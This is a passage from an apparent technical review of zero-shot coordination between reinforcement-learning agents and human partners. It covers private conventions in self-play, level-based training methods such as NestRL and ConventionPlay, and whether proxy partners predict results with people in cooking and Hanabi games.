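The theorem doesn't imply that an agent will do badly with typical people, because the partners in the proof are mathematical constructions. Nobody chooses a route around the kitchen by calculating when the agent is likely to give up. People also seem more forgiving than $\phi_1$. After a matcher made a mistake, the directors in the 2019 reference game kept cooperating and retained more of their description. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person under the same communication rules.

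Fading memory may also help. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret over time, on a measure closely related to adaptive regret, is impossible in general if partners can remember everything perfectly. Limiting how many rounds they remember is not enough. For example, the partner $\phi_1$ needs to remember only one round to keep playing $b^3$ forever once it has played it. Low regret becomes possible in principle if the influence of earlier events fades fast enough, whatever the recent moves were, though the general method may take too much computation to be practical. People's memories fade, but a person who has decided that an agent is useless may hold that opinion long after forgetting the reason.

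The simpler example of fictitious play probably applies better to people than the theorem does. Loftin and colleagues think people are more likely to build a model of their partner from experience and respond to it than to follow a learning rule with guaranteed low regret. In the Rock, Paper, Scissors research described earlier, people did seem to count their opponents' moves. But real sessions are short, so even a forgiving person may adapt too late. If a person counted every past game equally, an agent that walked clockwise for ten games and then reversed would need 11 more games to be certain of changing the person's mind, which is one more than a 20-game session would allow.

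Researchers could measure how quickly people switch conventions by having an agent walk clockwise for 5, 10 or 20 games, then reversing its direction and counting the games until the person follows. If the count rose with the length of the first phase, short trials would systematically underrate new conventions. If the count stayed at two or three games, an agent could safely experiment, and an adaptive proxy would need only a short memory.

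## Agents trained against partners that adapt

To prepare for people who switch conventions, an agent needs training partners that switch too. The easiest way to get such a partner is to train two learners together, so that each adjusts to the other, but the pair can settle on signals that nobody else understands.

### How private signals arise

Agents trained together can coordinate well with each other but badly with strangers, as a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows. Two players each pull one of ten levers at the same time, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two learners trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but a learner from another training run has probably settled on a different lever. Strangers who choose among the nine at random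 match once in nine tries on average, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out. Learners trained together avoid that lever because they can score more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and depend on hints about color and rank. One kind of jointly trained agent averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with its training partner, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

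Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by shuffling the names of the colors separately for each player during training, so that a signal tied to one color stopped working. This raised the score between agents from different training runs from 2.52 to 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an agent trained this way than with a leading self-play agent (15.75 against 9.15). However, the designer must know which parts of a game are interchangeable, and these are harder to identify in a kitchen than in a deck of cards.

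Joint training doesn't always lead to private signals. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Perhaps roads and lanes settle most of what two drivers would otherwise have to agree on.

### Training in levels

Another remedy is to train agents one level at a time. Level 0 is a simple partner that sends no signals. A level-1 agent learns to play with it and is then frozen. A level-2 agent then learns to play with the level-1 agent, and so on. No two agents learn at the same time, so they can't invent a signal together.

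A frozen partner can't help invent a signal, but a learner can still come to rely on accidental quirks in its play, and the next agent trained on that learner then builds on them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) started from a level-0 player that made random legal moves and trained five levels above it. The level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games in which the pair lost all its lives was 0.4% with the training partner and 19.8% with the others.

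Training all five levels together almost closed the gap (23.47 against 23.16), because each agent had to cope with a partner that was still changing. It also raised the score from 13.03 to 15.86 when the partner was a model cloned from about 209,000 human games. So frozen partners made the problem worse in Hanabi. But each agent there had only one partner, and relying on a partner's quirks should be harder when training with several partners that don't share them.

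### NestRL

*NestRL* trains with several frozen partners at each level. In its three-recipe kitchen, each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that neither cook can cross, and the cooks have 40 timesteps to deliver a dish. A round is five such episodes with the same partner.

At level 0, Biswas and colleagues wrote three programs, one for each recipe. A program takes the shortest path to its next job and never changes its recipe. A level-1 partner $\sigma$ learns to work with all three programs $\rho_r$, and the level-2 agent $\pi$ then learns to work with ten level-1 partners:

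$$\sigma_j\approx\arg\max_{\sigma}\frac13\sum_{r=1}^{3}J(\sigma,\rho_r),\qquad \pi\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J(\pi,\sigma_j)$$

The ten partners all have the same objective and differ because their training started from different random seeds.

A frozen level-1 partner no longer learns, but it is still responsive in the earlier sense. Its network keeps a running summary of the interaction, $z_t$, and its actions depend on both that summary and the state of the kitchen. If the agent picks up a carrot, the summary changes and the partner may go for a tomato. In the bounded-memory model, the researchers wrote the rule for giving way, whereas this partner learned one during training.

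Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no algorithm can cooperate with every adaptive partner, so Biswas and colleagues restrict the problem to a narrow class of partners, those that adapt to simple, rigid agents.

### The theorem

Biswas and colleagues also prove that, under three assumptions, agents trained in this way never learn a private signal. They define a signaling convention as a joint strategy that relies on an arbitrary protocol and is incompatible with every other good joint strategy. The assumptions are:

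1. The level-0 programs contain no such signals.
2. At each higher level, the agent learns an exact best response to at least two partners, and a single policy exists that does as well as possible with all of them.
3. The partners stay frozen while the agent learns.

The proof goes up one level at a time. A level-1 agent that does as well as possible with every level-0 program must be compatible with partners that use no private signals. By definition, a policy that depends on a private signal is not compatible with them, so the agent's policy can't depend on one. The same reasoning applies to level 2.

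The theorem depends heavily on the definition, which covers only signals that make an agent incompatible with everyone else. This leaves out the milder dependence in Hanabi, where the level-5 agent still scored 17 points with strangers. The second assumption is also demanding. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that a best response to a whole population may earn less with one partner than a specialist would, because it has to find out which partner it has. For example, an agent that waits to see which recipe a program is making falls a few timesteps behind one that knew from the start. Since training gave slightly less weight to later rewards, no single policy could quite match the specialists. The theorem explains why the method might work, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

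### Results with new partners

The researchers compared six network designs. They trained each one with the original level-0 programs, and then again with level-1 partners. Agents trained with the level-0 programs delivered about 95% of the time when paired with programs of that kind. The table shows how often they delivered with ten new level-1 partners.

| Design | How it keeps track of the partner | Trained with level 0 | Trained with level 1 |
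|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partner, with a bonus for being right | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Memory only | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does, starting afresh each episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | Like LIAM, but remembers earlier episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Predicts how the kitchen changes, using the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | Summarizes the interaction, without partner labels | 63% | 82% |

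All six designs improved, so the partners evidently matter more than the network's details. NestRL's own design came fourth under the new training.

The test favors the second column of results, though. The new partners came from the same procedure as the level-1 training partners, with different random seeds, although the researchers chose the two groups to work poorly with each other. Also, an agent trained only with level-0 programs is itself a level-1 agent, so the first column pairs two followers, while the second pairs a leader with a follower.

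In a second kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, but in this kitchen the researchers trained the other designs only in the original way. In a foraging game where both players must stand beside the same item and pick it up together, NestRL succeeded 86% of the time with new adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the next-best design. It also succeeded 94% of the time with rigid partners, which it had never trained with.

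To measure private signals, the researchers trained nine pairs jointly with IPPO, in which each learner runs PPO independently. These agents succeeded in every episode with their own partners but in 18.75% of episodes with partners from other runs. The level-trained agents lost 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points when they moved from familiar to new partners.

Private signals may explain only a small part of this contrast. If the nine jointly trained agents had split evenly among the three recipes, two of them would have shared a recipe only a quarter of the time, so disagreement over what to cook could account for most of the failures. Some pairs failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe, which is better evidence of private habits. The jointly trained agents also met new partners as committed as themselves, while the level-trained agents met partners that were ready to follow.

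### Waiting, leading and probing

The level-1 partners committed to a recipe after the program did in 85.5% of episodes in the three-recipe kitchen and in 94.0% in the larger one. Biswas and colleagues define committing as first picking up an ingredient of the recipe that ends up on the plate. Waiting makes sense with a program that never changes its recipe, though nobody programmed the partners to do it.

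The level-2 agent learned to lead such partners. It committed first in 79.6% of episodes in the smaller kitchen, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time. Agents trained in the original way committed first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, which often left both cooks waiting.

Leading is riskier in the larger kitchen because the partner may be unable to make the agent's recipe. There the agent learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it while the partner reacted. The partner picked up something it could use after a median of 12 timesteps if the agent's ingredient suited the partner, and after 29 if it didn't. When the first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched in 61% of episodes. It succeeded in 21% of those episodes and in none of the episodes where it didn't switch.

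So a failed probe rarely saved the episode: only about 13% of the episodes that began with an unsuitable ingredient ended in success. But the agent's first ingredient suited the partner 87% of the time, when a guess would be right a third of the time. An agent that guessed in the first episode of a round and remembered the answer for the other four would average

$$\frac{1/3+4}{5}\approx 87\%$$

If that is what happened, the probe pays off mainly in later episodes with the same partner.

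The researchers also tested GPT-6.1, a language model that had no training in the game. It chose among ready-made actions such as chopping or delivering, while the other agents had to control every step. With partners that could make every recipe, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with 82% for NestRL. With partners that could make only some recipes, it succeeded in 33% overall, rising from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth. Picking a recipe and sticking to it seems to be enough when the partner can make all of them, but finding out what a limited partner can make takes more skill.

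### ConventionPlay

Sriraman and colleagues build their method around partners with limits. Their level-0 partners learn by self-play from many random starts, so different ones settle on different conventions. The researchers pair them all and record each pair's score in a matrix, $X_{ij}=J(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$. Partners that score well and badly with the same others have similar rows, so a clustering algorithm assigns them to the same convention. The researchers choose the number of conventions in advance.

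Each level-1 partner then trains with a random subset of these conventions, more than one but not all. The final agent trains with both levels, so some of its partners never change and others can follow a few different conventions. NestRL's agent trains only with level-1 partners. ConventionPlay also allows arbitrary conventions at level 0, because the aim is to cope with whichever conventions a partner has.

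An invented example shows why the limits encourage probing. A game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner currently follows a convention worth 4 points a round, so going along with it earns 80. With probability $p$ the partner can also follow a convention worth 8. Finding out takes three rounds that earn nothing, after which the team uses the better convention if it can. Probing is worthwhile if

$$17\,[\,8p+4(1-p)\,]>80$$

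which means a $p$ above about 0.18. If every training partner is rigid, $p$ is zero and the agent should simply follow. If every partner can follow every convention, the agent can go straight to the best one. It has a reason to investigate only when partners differ in what they can do.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three games. In the first, the players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they try to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they pass an object back and forth and can build it in five different ways. The table covers the versions in which every convention had a different value. Each cell gives ConventionPlay's score, with whichever of its two clustering methods did better overall, followed by the best rival's score in that test. Scores are scaled to each game's range, and a score of 100 is impossible with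 many of the limited partners.

| Game | Rigid partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6, 37.4 | 52.6, 48.1 | 17.2, 15.9 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6, 56.5 | 66.1, 53.7 | 36.6, 27.9 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7, 44.3 | 53.7, 14.5 | 58.6, 24.8 |

The hand-written partners are useful because they didn't come from ConventionPlay's own training procedure. In the matching game, for instance, the partner repeats one action until the agent plays the only alternative the partner accepts, then plays that alternative from then on. ConventionPlay's lead is small in this game but substantial in the other two.

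The paper summarizes the results as a gain of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0% to 5% with rigid ones when conventions differ in value. The loss comes from probing. With a rigid partner stuck on the worst convention, ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds before adopting that convention, while most rivals adopted it within three. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with rigid partners and the best rival scored 81.3. With the other clustering method, ConventionPlay scored only 31.1 in the version shown in the table.

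Task-Relay also shows that two followers can fail to coordinate. In the version with equally valuable conventions, an agent trained with a five-level method from the Hanabi research scored 87.6 with rigid partners and 8.6 with trained adaptive ones, because each player kept waiting for the other to commit. ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both kinds of partner.

### Useful agents and lifelike partners

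Neither method uses human data to build its partners. NestRL's level-1 partners wait because they learned from programs that never give way, so their waiting isn't evidence of how people behave. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in ways other than reasoning about their partner, and they leave partner models based on human data to future work. Sriraman and colleagues didn't test their agent with people.

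NestRL did well with people in the 25-person study described earlier. Teams delivered in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 against 2.56, p = .018), and they felt less rushed with it. They also rated it as more proactive, but the difference was not significant (p = .071), which is a little surprising because the agent had learned to lead.

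The study did not isolate the effect of training partners, because PACE had trained with level-0 programs and also had a different network design from NestRL. PACE with level-1 training did as well as NestRL in simulation (83% against 82%), so that version would have been a better comparison for showing that the partners made the difference.

An even simpler baseline would have been a level-0 program that always makes the same salad. People who adapt should soon learn to go along with it. If this program also reached 80%, NestRL's success would be weak evidence that its training partners resemble people, since it would show only that people will follow a partner that sticks to one plan.

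The participants may also have been unusually ready to follow their partner. Before the main rounds, they played 11 episodes with rule-based partners, and the instructions warned them that a partner might prefer a different recipe. The level-1 partners had learned from rule-based partners too. Someone without that preparation might insist on their own recipe for longer.

One result supports using level-1 partners as proxies for people. PACE delivered 56% of the time with level-1 partners and 52.0% with people, and NestRL delivered 82% and 79.6% of the time. The level-0 programs would have predicted PACE's results with people much less accurately, since PACE succeeded with them about 95% of the time. But only two agents were compared, each tested with level-1 partners of its own network design, and people could behave differently from those partners and still produce similar success rates.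 The study's software recorded what people did, so the researchers could check how often people waited, how soon they reacted to the agent's first ingredient, and whether they took up its recipe as often as level-1 partners did (84%).

Resemblance to people matters less for training partners than for test partners, as with Fictitious Co-Play's half-trained networks. An agent that waits seems poor when tested with level-1 partners, because they also wait, but it might suit a person who likes to choose the recipe.

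## Do results with proxies predict results with people?

NestRL's success rate with its simulated partners was within three percentage points of its success rate with people, but one such match is weak evidence about proxies in general. Researchers can check whether a proxy predicts a person's next move, whether its play as a whole resembles human play, or whether the agents that do best with it also do best with people.

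A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another. A clone trained on cooks who circle the ring in both directions may predict each step as accurately as the current state allows, yet wander in a way that no recorded cook did. A partner that plays nothing like a person may still show that a self-play agent performs poorly with unfamiliar partners.

### Predicting and resembling people in Hanabi

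The proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* have been checked unusually thoroughly for how well they predict and resemble human players. The organizers built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi on hanab.live. All the games followed the H-Group conventions, a shared set of strategies for giving and reading hints.

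Each proxy started as a clone with an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running memory of the game. Because the clones broke down in unfamiliar situations, the organizers trained them further in self-play, minimizing

$$L(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_{\text{BC}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\sigma_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the player has seen and done so far. The first term rewards points, and the second penalizes departures from the original clone $\sigma_{\text{BC}}$. If the clone makes a move half the time and the proxy makes it 1% of the time, that move alone adds about 2 to the divergence. Training without the second term produced policies that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

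The extra training made the proxies much better at Hanabi but slightly worse at predicting people's moves. Average self-play scores rose by 3 to 4 points with two players and by about 14 to 16 with three. The two-player proxies each predicted 63% of the moves in human games they hadn't trained on, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, and the person's actual move was one of the two the proxy rated most likely 82% of the time. The three-player proxies predicted 43% and 44% of moves.

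To check overall resemblance, the organizers compared two averages. When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much players knew about the cards they played, people averaged 0.44 and the proxies 0.43 and 0.44. The three-player figures were nearly as close. These results are encouraging, but players who match on two averages can still have very different styles. The three-player proxies scored about 21 points on average, compared with 23.25 in the human games that the organizers released. The true gap may be smaller, because the released games include no score below 14 and so may leave out games that people lost outright.

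None of these checks concerns adaptation. Although a proxy's weights are fixed, its memory lets it respond to what its partner did earlier in the same game. The organizers argue that after an unexpected move, a proxy will account for its partner following a different convention. They don't test this, and the recordings probably contain few examples to learn it from, since the players all used conventions from the same collection. One could test it by finding human games in which a player departs from the conventions and measuring how well the proxy predicts the other player's moves from then on.

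The challenge's own results show that an agent can predict human moves well and still play badly with the proxies. Entrants can also try to predict human moves. Among the two-player baselines, the best predictor was a plain clone trained on the small public dataset, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.86, but it was also the worst partner, averaging 2.12 points out of 25 with the proxies. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, had a higher loss of 1.33 but averaged 21.04 points.

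The organizers leave direct tests with people to future work, but existing results allow a rough comparison. In the study by Hu and colleagues, members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent, whose training shuffles the colors, and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The two-player proxies averaged 13.91 with an Other-Play agent and 10.16 with a self-play agent. Both groups scored higher with the Other-Play agent, and their scores were fairly close. However, the studies used different trained agents, and the comparison covers only one pair of methods.

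### ZSC-Eval's partners

Test partners can be generated without human data. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generate up to 194 candidates much as HSP does, with private rewards and penalties for up to three kinds of event. They also train an approximate best response to each candidate and discard any candidate that can't deliver a single soup with its best response.

Many of the remaining candidates make the same demands on an agent. A partner that dislikes picking up onions and one that likes fetching dishes may both need someone else to fill the pot. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ, whether or not the partners themselves look different. They count how often each event happens while best response $i$ is playing, put the counts in a vector $\theta_i$, and look for a set of partners with a large determinant:

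$$\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. It is 0 if the best responses do the same things in the same proportions and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final set also includes earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners that score about half as much, to add less skilled players.

An agent's result with partner $\sigma_i$ is its score as a share of the best response's score:

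$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi,\sigma_i)=\frac{J(\pi,\sigma_i)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma_i),\sigma_i)}$$

Suppose an agent scores 60 with a weak partner, where the best response to that partner would score 80, and 150 with a strong partner, where the best response would score 300. The agent's raw score is higher with the strong partner, but its share of the best-response score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The researchers combine these ratios into one figure by averaging the middle half of them. This makes the result more stable but leaves out the partners with whom the agent does worst, who may matter a great deal if some real people resemble them.

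### Comparing the order of methods

Wang and colleagues then asked whether tests with these partners put methods in the same order as tests with people. They analyzed data from 145 people, who each played once with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens. The published comparison covers five methods. One of them, COLE, keeps adding partners to its population during training. The table ranks the methods separately for each kind of partner, and 1 is the best rank.

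| Kitchen | Partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | ZSC-Eval's partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Cloned human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
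| | Cloned human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between method $j$'s two ranks and there are $n$ methods,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Partners built without human data thus matched the human order at least as well as a clone of human play did. But five methods are too few to establish much. They can be ranked in 120 orders, of which one matches the human order perfectly and four others, each with two neighbors swapped, give a correlation of 0.90. A random order would therefore reach 0.90 or more with probability 5/120, or 4.2%. A two-sided test also counts orders equally close to a perfect reversal, which doubles the probability to 8.3%, so only a perfect match, at 1.7%, is significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.90 is also significant under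 a one-sided test, which is defensible here because nobody expects a proxy to reverse the human order. The clone's 0.60 is not significant under either test, with a one-sided probability of 17.5%.

Much of the agreement also comes from self-play, which finished last with every kind of partner, as most researchers would have guessed. Without self-play, the clone's correlations fall to 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 0.20 in Counter Circuit, while those for ZSC-Eval's partners are 0.80 and 1.00. The clone's poor result in Counter Circuit comes entirely from HSP and MEP swapping first and third place. The ranks don't measure how far apart those two methods were with people, so the swap could reflect a large error or a near tie.

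ZSC-Eval might also favor HSP, which trains agents with partners made in much the same way as ZSC-Eval's, although the two methods choose partners and limit rewards differently. The table shows no clear sign of this bias. HSP does better with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people only in Coordination Ring, and there it does just as well with the clone as with ZSC-Eval's partners.

Wang and colleagues also divided their test partners into a stronger and a weaker half by how well each played with a copy of itself. With the stronger half, current methods got a smaller share of the achievable score and gained less from larger training populations. The researchers suggest that those populations contain too few kinds of expert. This may matter for people who improve with practice, because an agent that suits a beginner could fall further short of the achievable score as its partner gets better,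 even while their joint score rises.

### Other studies with both proxies and people

Proxies and people often agree about which method is best. The 2019 clone-trained agent, MEP and PECAN each ranked first or close to first with both. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the new method beat its rivals in all five kitchens with cloned proxies and with 40 people. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington report that CECP also beat its rivals, on average across five kitchens with the proxy and in two kitchens with people. However, the winner in each case was the paper's own new method. Its developers had an incentive to keep improving it until it did well, and they might not have published it if it had failed with people.

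The order of the other methods is less consistent. The state-blocking paper reports cross-play scores for every method, with partners from other runs of the same method. Averaged over the five kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play came second with 224 points. E3T, which trains with a mixture of the agent's own policy and random moves, scored 126, and MEP scored 108. With people, E3T came second with 2.6 deliveries a game, MEP came third with 2.1, and Fictitious Co-Play made 1.4. Across the six methods tested both ways, the rank correlation between cross-play scores and deliveries with people is 0.03. It rises to 0.46 if the cross-play average excludes Asymmetric Advantages, where scores approach 500 and dominate the average. Each method has different partners in this kind of cross-play, so a low score may partly reflect a weak partner.

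The clearest disagreement between results with proxies and results with people comes from Biswas, Palod and colleagues (*Who is Helping Whom?*, 2025). They tested four methods with a learned human proxy and with 36 people, including five in a pilot study.

| Method | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
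| COLE | 100 | 76.2 | 200 | 56.9 |
| HSP | 160 | 41.1 | 180 | 60.6 |
| MEP | 140 | 50.0 | 180 | 44.1 |
| FCP | 100 | 22.6 | 120 | 35.3 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 60 points more than COLE with the proxy and 35 points less with people. The rank correlation between proxy and human scores is about −0.1 there and 0.6 in Forced Coordination. Every proxy score is a whole number of soups, which would be unusual for an average over many varied games, so the proxy results may come from only a few distinct games.

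Results also differ between human studies. In Counter Circuit, people in Wang and colleagues' study did best with HSP, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE. People in the 2025 study did best with COLE, followed by MEP, HSP and FCP. The correlation between these two orders is −0.8, so no proxy could have matched both. The studies drew on different participants and may have used different trained versions of each method. Two other studies found opposite results on whether human data helps. People scored higher with Fictitious Co-Play than with a clone-trained agent in Strouse and colleagues' study, but lower in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. When a proxy doesn't reproduce the order found in one study, the proxy may therefore predict people's results poorly, or the study may have measured the order poorly.

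Agents trained with clones of human players have a particular advantage when the test partner is also a clone. The generative-agents paper points out that a cloned model covers only part of the range of play in the human data. An agent can do well by fitting that part, and a second clone of similar recordings will probably cover much the same part. The Hanabi results are consistent with this concern. An agent trained with a clone of the full dataset averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, almost as many as the proxies scored among themselves (22.76). The proxies were developed from clones of the same dataset, so the agent had effectively trained with a partner similar to them. The organizers list this score only as a reference point. They also keep the proxies and most of the data private and allow each entrant a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it harder to tune an agent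 to the proxies' quirks.

### High scores with little cooperation

A proxy that predicted people's scores exactly could still miss how the team earned them. In the 2025 study, Biswas and colleagues counted handovers, in which one player's action makes the other's possible, such as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. A handover counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and didn't simply go back and forth.

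In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, teams with more constructive handovers scored higher (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE had the highest average score with people there, but its teams made fewer than two constructive handovers a game. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination.

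The researchers conclude that the agents often fail to cooperate, which may be too harsh. Two cooks who share the pots and stay out of each other's way are also cooperating, but the measure doesn't count this. It also counts any onion placed on the counter as the start of a handover, although a person may have put it down only to free their hands. People rated their partners' responsiveness in Counter Circuit at 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3 (p = .003).

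A test with a scripted partner gives stronger evidence that a method can do well with the learned proxy and fail with another partner. The scripted partner always put onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. HSP had the best score with the learned proxy in that kitchen, 160 points, but scored zero with the scripted partner, as did FCP. MEP scored 43 and COLE scored 36. A person who decided to pass onions to HSP would presumably have to give up that plan, and nobody could have known this from HSP's score with the proxy.

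The proxy's own cooperation didn't match people's either. With COLE in Counter Circuit, the proxy took part in 7.5 constructive handovers while the team made five soups, whereas people took part in 1.9 while their teams made nearly four.

### How long people play with each agent

Nearly all these comparisons concern strangers. The table shows how much each person played with the same agent in the same kitchen.

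| Study | Games | Length of each game |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CECP) | 1 | 200 timesteps |
| Carroll and colleagues (2019) | 1 | 400 timesteps |
| Wang and colleagues (ZSC-Eval) | 1 | 400 timesteps, about a minute |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Biswas and colleagues (handovers, 2025) | 1 | 60 seconds |
| TALENTS | 1 | 2,400 timesteps, four minutes |
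| NestRL | 10, in two rounds of five | Up to 40 timesteps |

In several of these studies, people played with the same method in more than one kitchen, but most methods train a separate agent for each kitchen, so the agent's habits may have differed between kitchens. NestRL's ten games add up to at most 400 timesteps, the length of one ordinary game. Because each pair starts over ten times, researchers can still see whether it settles on a recipe sooner each time.

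A minute is long enough to see whether an agent blocks the way or ignores an onion on the counter, but too short to see whether people would learn the agent's route, or come to trust the agent, tire of it or give up on it. A minute also gives an adaptive proxy almost no chance to do better than a fixed one. If people haven't had time to change, a fixed proxy that reproduces their first minute could pass all three tests.

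To tell the two kinds of proxy apart, researchers would need to compare agents round by round. Let $J_n$ be the expected score in round $n$. The difference between agents $A$ and $B$ with a given partner is

$$\Delta_n=J_n(A)-J_n(B)$$

With a fixed proxy and agents that start afresh each round, $\Delta_n$ is the same in every round. In the earlier invented example, it stayed at −40 with the proxy, but with people it rose from −40 in the first round to +30 by the fourth and stayed there, so the proxy's error grew from 0 to 70 points. An adaptive proxy would be worth its extra complexity if it reproduced that change for people and agents it hadn't been fitted to.

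### A direct test of cross-play

Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to test whether cross-play predicts success with people. They plan to have 100 participants play their version of Lunar Lander, which would let them compare how the agents rank with people to how they rank in cross-play. They had not yet run the study when they described the plan in October 2026.

The study should measure each agent's score with people fairly precisely, but recruiting more participants would not increase the number of agents to compare. The paper compares four kinds of agent, which can be ranked in only 24 ways. If the study uses the same four, even a perfect match between their rankings with proxies and with people would have a two-sided probability of 8.3% by chance. Three of the four also scored almost the same in cross-play with the same unfamiliar partners, so those scores can't firmly predict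 their order with people.

Testing more agents would help more than recruiting more people. In a two-sided test, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.65 to be significant with ten agents, but only about 0.45 with 20. Researchers already have the extra agents, because they usually train several copies of each method from different random seeds. Copies of one method tend to be similar, so 20 agents from four methods would provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. Testing them would still show whether a proxy can identify the better copies of a method, which comparing method averages can't show.
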